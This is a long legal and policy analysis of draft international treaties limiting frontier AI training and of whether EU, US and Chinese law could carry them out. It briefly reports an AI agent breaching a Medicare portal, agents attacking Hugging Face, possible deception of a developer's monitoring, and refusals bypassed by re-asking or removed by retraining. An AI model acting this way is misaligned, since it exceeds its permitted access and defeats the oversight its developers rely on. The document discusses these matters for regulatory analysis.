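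In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that states first pass national laws requiring developers to assess risks before large training runs, improve their security, accept audits of data centres and submit models to independent tests. An international agency would then check each country's rules. A separate agreement would bar states without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips.

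Belfield's plan deals most directly with states that join a treaty but never legislate, which would lose access to the hardware their companies need. The threat is credible because, as Belfield notes, only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in producing AI chips. It would work best against states that import chips. It would put less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on China as its own industry grows.

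The same Canadian run would face very different rules under the four designs:

| Design | Limit on training | Treatment of a 5 × 10²³ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese approval |
| Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | National regulation |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Pause if the risk is unacceptable | Audits, if the run is above a threshold still to be set |
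| Belfield | Regulators may refuse a run they consider too risky | No special scrutiny below about 10²⁶ FLOP |

### Is training compute the right measure?

A company and its regulator can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross a compute threshold. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so a law based on abilities might apply only after the danger had appeared. Large training runs also need many expensive chips, which are easier to find than software.

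Critics reply that a compute threshold is a poor guide to danger. Scholefield and colleagues explain that the link between compute and ability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could be more harmful than a large one that translates novels. Defenders usually answer that the threshold is only a first filter, after which regulators examine the model itself. That answer works for Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, but it is less convincing for an outright ban, where exceeding the threshold is enough to trigger the prohibition.

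Training methods are also improving, and Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A company could then train it in about a week on 16 H100 chips, without reporting the run or registering the chips. A single discovery could also undo several years of planning. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounted for about two years' worth of progress.

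This is the main reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. The draft also lets the head of the agency change the thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. National laws could keep up by referring to the agency's current thresholds instead of copying them, as Kiribati's chemical weapons act does with amendments to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

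But criminal law is harder to adapt. A run might be lawful when it began but above the limit a week later, and many countries forbid retroactive punishment. The safest course would be to order the company to stop and punish it only if it continued.

Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international oversight ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because they think setting it too high could be fatal. Their ban starts below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so a company could lawfully run an existing model but not train a weaker one from scratch. The draft would leave existing models in use, although Scher and colleagues point out that naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap warships they already had.

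Developers can also get more from a finished model by giving it more computing time to answer each question or by finding better instructions for it. The draft's training limits don't cover these methods. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not clearly have the ability to do much themselves to advance superintelligence. They accept that if models could automate much of AI research, states would have to supervise how people used them as well as how companies trained them. That judgement is more than a year old and the field changes quickly, so negotiators would have to reassess current models before relying on a limit that covers only training.

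### The use of force

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These may include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The country concerned need not be a party, and the data centre may belong to a private company.

Under the draft, any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The state that acts must publish its reasons, may not annex territory and must stop once the threat has gone. Other parties agree not to retaliate.

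The legal basis is weak. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, but a company's training run would be hard to classify as either. The agreement could not remove the Charter's protection for countries that had not joined, because a treaty does not bind outsiders and the Charter overrides UN members' other treaties.

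Scher and colleagues answer that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments use force against programmes they fear, but not that the attacks were lawful. Iran's government also ran the programme that was attacked, whereas a strike on a private data centre would use force against a country whose government might only have supervised a company badly.

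The rules would also protect some countries better than others. The Executive Council reviews each action but decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. A smaller country with poor regulators would have no such protection, and staying outside the agreement would not help because Article XII covers outsiders too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could simply not mention the use of force, as similar agreements often do. That would avoid a clause of doubtful legality but, if their argument is right, somewhat weaken deterrence.

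### When the limits would end

Governments that give up some of AI's benefits will want to know when they can have them back. In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave before then.

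Finke compared several conditions for raising a compute limit. Progress in safety research would track the danger most closely, but experts don't agree on how much progress is enough. A fixed end date is easy to verify but isn't necessarily connected to safety, and companies that expected the limit to lapse could use the final months to prepare for much larger runs. A long period without AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since restricted models may behave well even if more powerful ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident on purpose.

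Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to build one. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

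The MIRI draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that time, the departing state must surrender or disable all its covered chip clusters, including privately owned ones. The US government would probably owe the owners compensation under the Constitution. A government that left because it wanted larger training runs would have little reason to give up the equipment for them, so in practice this clause depends on the threat of force. Under Finke's terms, the same government could release its companies from the limit in four months and let them keep their chips.

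### From drafts to official talks

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, so they outline a slower route that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. Secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs would come next, then tests of ways to verify limits, and finally binding rules.

Official talks are still at an early stage of that route. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the American announcement included a channel for AI incidents. Neither arrangement requires a government to license a developer or limit a training run.

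Some of the companies that a treaty would restrict may be open to one. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured slower development, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. These remarks did not amount to accepting foreign inspectors in their data centres or criminal penalties for their staff.

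## Whether present AI laws could carry out such a treaty

No AI law in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires developers to get a licence before training a model, and none gives foreign inspectors the right to enter developers' premises. A government that joined one of the draft treaties would need new legislation for both. For some other duties, it could build on existing law, which defines frontier models and requires developers to report to a named authority.

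The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation* contains a checklist, and most of its items concern legal provisions that an AI treaty would need too. The table applies this checklist to the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and China's Interim Measures on generative AI services of 2023. The Illinois act is the strictest of three similar state laws. The table replaces the checklist's ban on chemical weapons with a ban on training above a compute limit.

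| Checklist item | EU AI Act | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Arts. 3 and 51: systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | S. 5: frontier models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Art. 22: generative AI, no compute threshold |
| Control regime | Arts. 53 and 55: documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | Ss. 10 and 15: safety framework, audits, incident reports | Art. 17: security assessment and algorithm filing |
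| Ban on large training runs | None; Art. 5 bans certain uses of AI | None; s. 18 bars only developers that have not filed a statement | None; Art. 4 bans certain content |
| Criminal penalties | None; Art. 101 provides for fines | None; ss. 18 and 25 provide for civil penalties | Art. 21: only under other laws |
| Reach abroad | Art. 2: foreign companies that supply the EU market | S. 18: models developed, deployed or operated partly in the state | Arts. 2 and 20: foreign services offered to the public in mainland China |
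| Power to make regulations | Art. 51: Commission may change the thresholds | S. 18: agency sets forms and fees | Art. 16: ministries may write graded rules |
| Responsible authority | Art. 88: European Commission | Ss. 15 and 25: emergency management agency and attorney general | Art. 16: cyberspace regulator and other ministries |
| Declarations | Art. 52: notice within two weeks | S. 18: yearly statement about the company | Art. 17: filing for public services |
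| Licence before training | None; Art. 52 requires only notice | None; s. 18 gives no power to refuse a statement | None; Art. 17 concerns public services |
| Inspectors' access | Art. 92: officials may evaluate the model | S. 10: private auditors only | Art. 19: officials may inspect |
| Confidentiality | Art. 78 | Ss. 10 and 15 | Art. 19 |

The thresholds in these laws are also far higher than the draft treaties would need. Scher and colleagues' draft would require international approval for the Canadian run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but the state laws would not cover it and the developer would not have to notify the European Commission. The EU comes closest. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate text normally counts as general-purpose, so its developer has to document it.

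### The European Commission's powers

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Because the duty to notify can apply before training ends, it is the nearest equivalent in present law to a duty to declare a training run. But the Commission can't forbid the run. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trained a model in Europe purely for internal research could probably avoid most of the rules.

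The Commission has much more power over models on the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can request access to the model through its software interface or by other technical means, including source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

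A company that breaks the rules or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These rules provide for technical access to a model, but not entry to a data centre. Article 75 adds wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and under EU market surveillance law those powers include entering business premises. Officials might use these powers to check a product, but they would be a poor basis for counting chips or watching a training run. An inspector from a treaty organisation might qualify as one of the Commission's independent experts, but would then be working for the Commission and checking compliance with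 the AI Act. Member states would also have to create any criminal offences, since the Act contains none for model developers.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supplied much of the wording for the other two laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and place most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

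| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before development | None | Disclosure statement, s. 1428 | Disclosure statement, s. 18 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, s. 22757.13 | 72 hours, s. 1422 | 72 hours, s. 15 |
| Yearly independent audit | None in s. 22757.12 | None in s. 1421 | From 2028, s. 10 |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation, s. 22757.15 | $1 million, then $3 million, s. 1427 | $1 million, then $3 million, s. 25 |
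| Power to make regulations | Limited, s. 22757.13 | Yes, s. 1429 | Forms and fees, s. 18 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describe the penalties and filing duties that New York and Illinois share. The New York section numbers come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

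From January 2027 no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This filing duty resembles a licence, but the agency has no stated power to reject a statement because the training would be dangerous. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and need not mention the model, the planned compute or the data centre. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, while the developers covered have revenue of at least $500 million. The state may add other penalties, but even $3 million would be a small part of the cost of a frontier model.

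The main safety duty in California, New York and Illinois is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework requirements in California and New York as identical. Each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and in California and Illinois the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. A treaty would need governments to set the limits, since developers could otherwise comply while setting quite different ones.

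Incident reporting duties are also narrow. Under the California and Illinois definitions, the theft of a model's parameters is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, but a treaty body would want to hear about the theft before anyone used the model to hurt people. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, yet OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach unless the agent had also deceived the company's own monitoring in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

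Illinois's audits come closest to inspection. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other. It then sends state officials a redacted report. An OPCW inspector, by contrast, reports to an organisation the company did not hire. California added a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

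The laws apply to foreign companies with customers in the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible there, which means practically every major developer in the world. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says that New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. But the checklist requires penal law to apply to a country's nationals abroad. An Illinois engineer who trained a secret model overseas, with no users in Illinois, would probably be outside the state's law.

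California and Illinois already protect employees who report catastrophic risks, as Scher and colleagues' draft requires. But the new protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, not other staff or contractors.

### China's filing rules

Chinese law gives officials more control over public release. Under the Interim Measures, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators have made companies complete a filing before offering a large language model to the public, so the filing works much like a licence.

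The Measures do not control training in the same way. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a laboratory that trained a very capable model and kept it for internal research. They also set no compute threshold that would trigger a report. The security assessment mainly concerns the content a model might produce for its users. A technical document issued in 2024 specifies at least 2,000 test questions and focuses on illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination, and violations of other people's rights. Those tests would provide little evidence of whether a model could escape its developer's control.

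Chinese officials have a right to inspect services, and providers must cooperate and explain where their training data came from, how people labelled it and how their algorithms work. The officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. Extending these powers to unreleased models would probably be easier in China than creating them from nothing in the United States. However, the Measures do not let Chinese officials bring foreign inspectors. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added general support for monitoring AI risks but did not require a licence for training.

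### American federal law in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. It briefly had a reporting rule much closer to what a treaty would need. An executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the location of very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later president could just as easily undo a treaty duty that rested on such an order alone.

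Recent executive action has not replaced it. The September 2026 White House accord is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the accompanying order, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, imposes no obligations on private parties. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report. It is expected to examine whether laboratories should have to notify the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

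Export controls on chips are the exception because, unlike the state AI laws, the export control statute already combines licences, detailed regulations and criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. The statute could support a treaty's restrictions on sending chips to non-members. But it controls exports and foreign access, so an American company that trains a model at home on its own chips normally needs no export licence.

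The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Wilful violations of an emergency order could bring up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*. The bill would fill two of the gaps in the table by letting the government stop a training run and prosecute those who continued it. But this power would be for emergencies, and a treaty that banned every run above a fixed limit would need a rule that applied without a finding of imminent danger.

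The bill may change substantially before any vote. Its original version would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full revised text was not yet public. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

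Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a planned bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills.

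### What Congress would have to enact

A treaty could override conflicting state law, because the Constitution makes treaties and federal statutes supreme, but ratification alone would probably not be enough. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow an International Court of Justice judgment, because the treaties behind it were not self-executing. It also held that the President could not make Texas comply by memorandum. Draft AI treaties direct governments to legislate, so American courts would likely find that they are not self-executing either. Congress would have to pass a statute, which would displace conflicting rules in California or Illinois.

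Congress almost certainly has the power to pass a law carrying out such a treaty. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds that carried out a treaty with Britain, even though lower courts had struck down a similar law passed before the treaty. Justice Scalia attacked that decision in *Bond*, and the present Court might narrow it. But a law on frontier AI need not depend on *Holland*, since Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and developers sell their models across the country and abroad. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, already relies on commerce in its definitions. This link to commerce gives an AI statute a firmer footing than the chemical weapons law had in *Bond*, where prosecutors used it against a local assault.

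Congress could not simply order Illinois's emergency management agency to run the scheme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that the federal government may not conscript state officers to carry out a federal programme. A federal agency would therefore have to do the work unless states volunteered. To carry out a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft, Congress would need to provide for at least:

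- a ban on training above the limit, with criminal penalties that also cover Americans abroad
- a federal authority that licenses smaller runs and keeps a register of chip clusters
- a duty on companies to supply the data that the United States must declare
- inspectors' access, with a procedure for owners who refuse
- protection of trade secrets, and rules on conflicting state laws

American courts may also refuse to enforce later changes to the treaty's limits. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, about how much of a harmful pesticide countries could still use. It ruled this way partly because it doubted that Congress could hand such power to an international body. Giving later treaty amendments automatic effect, as Kiribati does, would therefore be risky in the United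 States. If an AI agency lowered its compute threshold, it would be safer for an American regulator to adopt the new figure itself.

### Searches, speech and property

A treaty cannot remove constitutional rights. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if the owner refuses entry. A judge can grant one under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the owner has broken the law. Frontier AI would be difficult to add to the industries whose long history of close regulation lets inspectors enter without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

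Congress could reuse the warrant procedure from the 1998 chemical weapons Act for short visits by foreign inspectors. It is less suited to the continuous monitoring in Scher and colleagues' draft, so Congress might instead make consent to monitoring a condition of a training licence. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), a case about union organisers' access to farms, the Court treated a compulsory right of entry as a taking of property that required compensation. But it indicated that governments may generally require inspections in return for a licence. How much monitoring they may require is less certain. Inspectors who disclosed a company's secrets could expose the government to a separate claim for compensation.

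The First Amendment would matter most for limits on research and publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that computer source code can be protected speech, so developers might argue that training a model is also protected. However, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A compute limit would probably survive a First Amendment challenge for a similar reason, since it restricts the use of machines regardless of the ideas the model might express.

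Confidential reports on chips and FLOP should also be defensible, because they are factual and serve a regulatory purpose. Published assessments of a model's dangers are more open to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish an opinion on catastrophic risk has the same defect, and could use this argument against the state laws as well as a treaty.

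A ban on publishing more efficient training methods would be hardest to defend. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on whether the ban was lawful. It was also easier to show that a bomb design was dangerous than it would be for a paper on more efficient training, which might help a hospital as much as a company trying to build superintelligence. Congress could restrict only large experiments with less legal risk, but Scher and colleagues consider restrictions on publication necessary too if a compute limit is to stay effective.

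## Regulating lawful firms or suppressing illicit actors, and which design suits AI

The treaties described so far use two designs to restrain private actors. Under the first, a state supervises a lawful industry, such as pesticide manufacturing, through declarations, licences and inspections. Under the second, it criminalises an act, such as a sect making sarin, and relies on police, courts and extradition. The draft AI treaties mostly use the first design, which relies on governments knowing who the developers are.

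### The two designs compared

Supervision works best when the regulator can find the firms and the firms have something to lose. A company with a plant, customers and a licence has good reasons to report accurately. Criminal law also covers people who would never apply for a licence, and the police don't need a register of them. But the police usually act only after they learn of a plot or an attack.

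| Design and instrument | Actor | Duty of the state | Information flow | Sanction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision: Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VI | Chemical firms | Regulate, declare, admit inspectors | Firm to National Authority to OPCW | Set by national law | Nobody inspects undeclared sites |
| Supervision: amended nuclear material convention | Licensed operators | License and regulate security | Operator to national regulator | National sanctions | No outside check on weak security |
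| Supervision: Resolution 1540, paragraph 3 | Holders and shippers of sensitive goods | Secure goods and control exports | State to 1540 Committee | Set by national law | Missing export controls |
| Supervision: Council of Europe AI convention, not in force | Private AI companies | Address risks by a chosen means | State to other parties | Set by national law | Reliance on voluntary codes |
| Suppression: Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Any person or company | Make banned acts crimes | State to OPCW, about its laws | Criminal penalties | Missing or partial statute |
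| Suppression: Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Anyone under the state's jurisdiction | Prohibit and prevent | Voluntary forms | Set by national law | Nobody checks the law |
| Suppression: Resolution 1540, paragraph 2 | Non-state actors | Prohibit weapons work | State to 1540 Committee | Set by national law | Vague minimum standard |
| Suppression: nuclear conventions' criminal articles | Thieves, saboteurs, terrorists | Punish, and extradite or prosecute | State to state, about suspects | Criminal penalties | Suspect is in a state outside the treaty |

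In practice the designs depend on each other. Khan's network bought centrifuge parts from a lawful factory, and an export licensing office might have questioned the sale. A supplier who must check its customers can warn the police about a strange order, and an inspector has more influence over a firm whose managers could go to prison for lying. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), a draft contribution to a UN report on terrorism, lists the organisation's visits to industrial sites among the activities that help keep chemical weapons from terrorists. The visits probably help only modestly, because the thresholds for most routine inspections are high.

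The legal scholars Villalobos and Maas warn in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* against choosing a model for AI by resemblance alone. They argue that many proposals for AI institutions rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies" and could copy bodies that do not suit the problem. They prefer a broad framework convention with specific, strong duties on the issues where states already agree. Their warning is a good reason to test the two designs on particular AI activities before asking which treaty AI resembles.

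### A few large developers

Supervision suits companies that train frontier models. Few companies can afford the training, and their data centres use so much land and electricity that they are hard to hide. Governments also have decades of experience licensing firms whose products are useful but dangerous.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues from these advantages for a system that could halt large training runs worldwide. The proposal draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, nuclear safeguards and export controls. It would regulate how chips are made, sold and used, partly through familiar measures such as export licences, chip registers and checks on buyers. It would also build limits into the chips, which might stop after a set number of operations or need a new licence to keep working. A forbidden run would then be difficult to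 carry out as well as illegal. Chemical weapons inspectors never had this kind of control over a chemical reactor. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware measures are not ready for use.

Governments may not want to apply such controls to their own companies. Hardly any state wants terrorists to have nerve agents, so the criminal clauses mostly require what governments already favour. But the United States and China want their developers to build more capable models, for economic and military reasons. Even Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support strict limits, do not assume that the political will for them exists.

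Governments also need industry's help. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, the acting head of American chemical, biological and nuclear defence programmes, told a London conference that "super intelligent systems" and automated chemistry were among the technologies making chemical weapons easier to acquire and use. She called collaboration with industry her team's highest priority, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*. She did not say which companies she meant, but a government that depends on AI developers for its defence has a reason to be lenient with them.

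The best reply is that states have regulated other industries they wanted to succeed. Many governments promoted nuclear power while licensing reactors, and under the amended nuclear material convention they should keep the regulator independent of the bodies that promote nuclear power. A serious accident can also damage an industry more than regulation does. This reply works well for security rules and tests, which let a developer keep building, but is weaker for a cap on training, which would deny the host state the models it wants.

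The host state's interest also affects how much outside checking a treaty needs. A cap on frontier training is closer to nuclear safeguards, where the concern is the government itself, than to protection against theft. If only a developer's own government certified that it had obeyed the cap, rival states would have little reason to believe the certification.

Criminal law would still matter for a developer that hid a cluster or lied about the size of a training run. But if a treaty only required states to criminalize forbidden runs, prosecutors would have to discover them without declarations or inspectors, probably after the runs had finished.

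### Many users of open models

Some developers publish the parameters of their models, known as open-weight models, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. A state cannot regulate someone who adapts an open-weight model at home by revoking a licence or inspecting a plant, because that person has neither.

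The compute thresholds in the draft treaties would miss most adaptation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would then take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP), less than a two-hundredth of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require a report. At the chip speeds they assume, the job would take under an hour on 16 H100 chips, too small a cluster to require registration.

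How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests of hacking ability from mid-2026. The best open model tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and each run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model.

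Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research organisation's list of findings, puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that the gap in general ability averaged four months from January to May 2026. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, reads the same index as showing a gap of roughly three to seven months since the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 came out in early 2025, but warns that standardised tests give an incomplete picture.

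The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American test found a later open model, Kimi K3, also far behind. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A planner could reasonably assume a gap of four months to a little over a year.

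That is short by treaty standards. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's fast route for listing new chemicals can take nine months or more, and many national laws lag by years. The hardware users need is also becoming ordinary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

According to AISI, the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once the parameters are public. Users can then often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI's testers asked again a few times.

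The best answer to the problem of copying is to supervise developers before they publish. Few companies can train an open model near the frontier, so a government could require tests and a licence for publication even though it cannot supervise everyone who downloads the model. But a model released anywhere is available everywhere, so one capable developer outside the treaty could defeat a rule on publication. By contrast, a cap on training could achieve much of its purpose if it covered the few countries with large developers and data centres. The United States has not solved the problem of open releases at home either. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, but it left out open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

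A publication licence would have drawbacks. Open models let a hospital keep its data on its own machines, and some safety research, including AISI's, needs access to the parameters. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both points are sound, and they favour a licence based on tests for particular dangerous abilities over a ban on all open release.

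Criminal law suits the users themselves better, provided it punishes the harmful act and not adapting a model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Researchers did this to measure a risk, but a thief could do the same to rob people, and a law against adapting models would apply to both. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by making purpose part of the definition of a weapon.

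A duty to extradite or prosecute, like the one in the nuclear conventions, would also help when the attacker and the victim are in different countries, but it would not help police identify an attacker who ran the model on a private computer and left no record with any AI company.

### The OPCW's 2026 report on AI

Chemical weapons provide a more specific test because a treaty already bans the weapons an AI user might try to make. In March 2026, a temporary working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers published its findings in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group had 15 members from 14 countries, and the European Union and the United States helped fund it. China hosted one of its meetings.

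The group found that AI was already changing the chemistry that the Convention covers. Software can propose new molecules, predict their toxicity and plan how to make them, all of which could reduce the time and skill needed to design a weapon. The report cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be very toxic, including some that resembled known chemical warfare agents. These computer predictions give little indication of how hard the molecules would be to make.

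Automated laboratories could reduce that difficulty too. Customers of a cloud laboratory order experiments over the internet, and machines carry them out. Someone might design a molecule and have it made without handling a chemical or buying equipment. The group concluded that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might then give authorities "only a partial picture".

The report identified three safeguards for companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis: checking who their users are, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. However, its recommendations impose no duties on these companies. It recommended that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of them, pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks. It also recommended that the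 OPCW identify signs of misuse for national authorities to watch for, such as unusual queries or anonymous connections.

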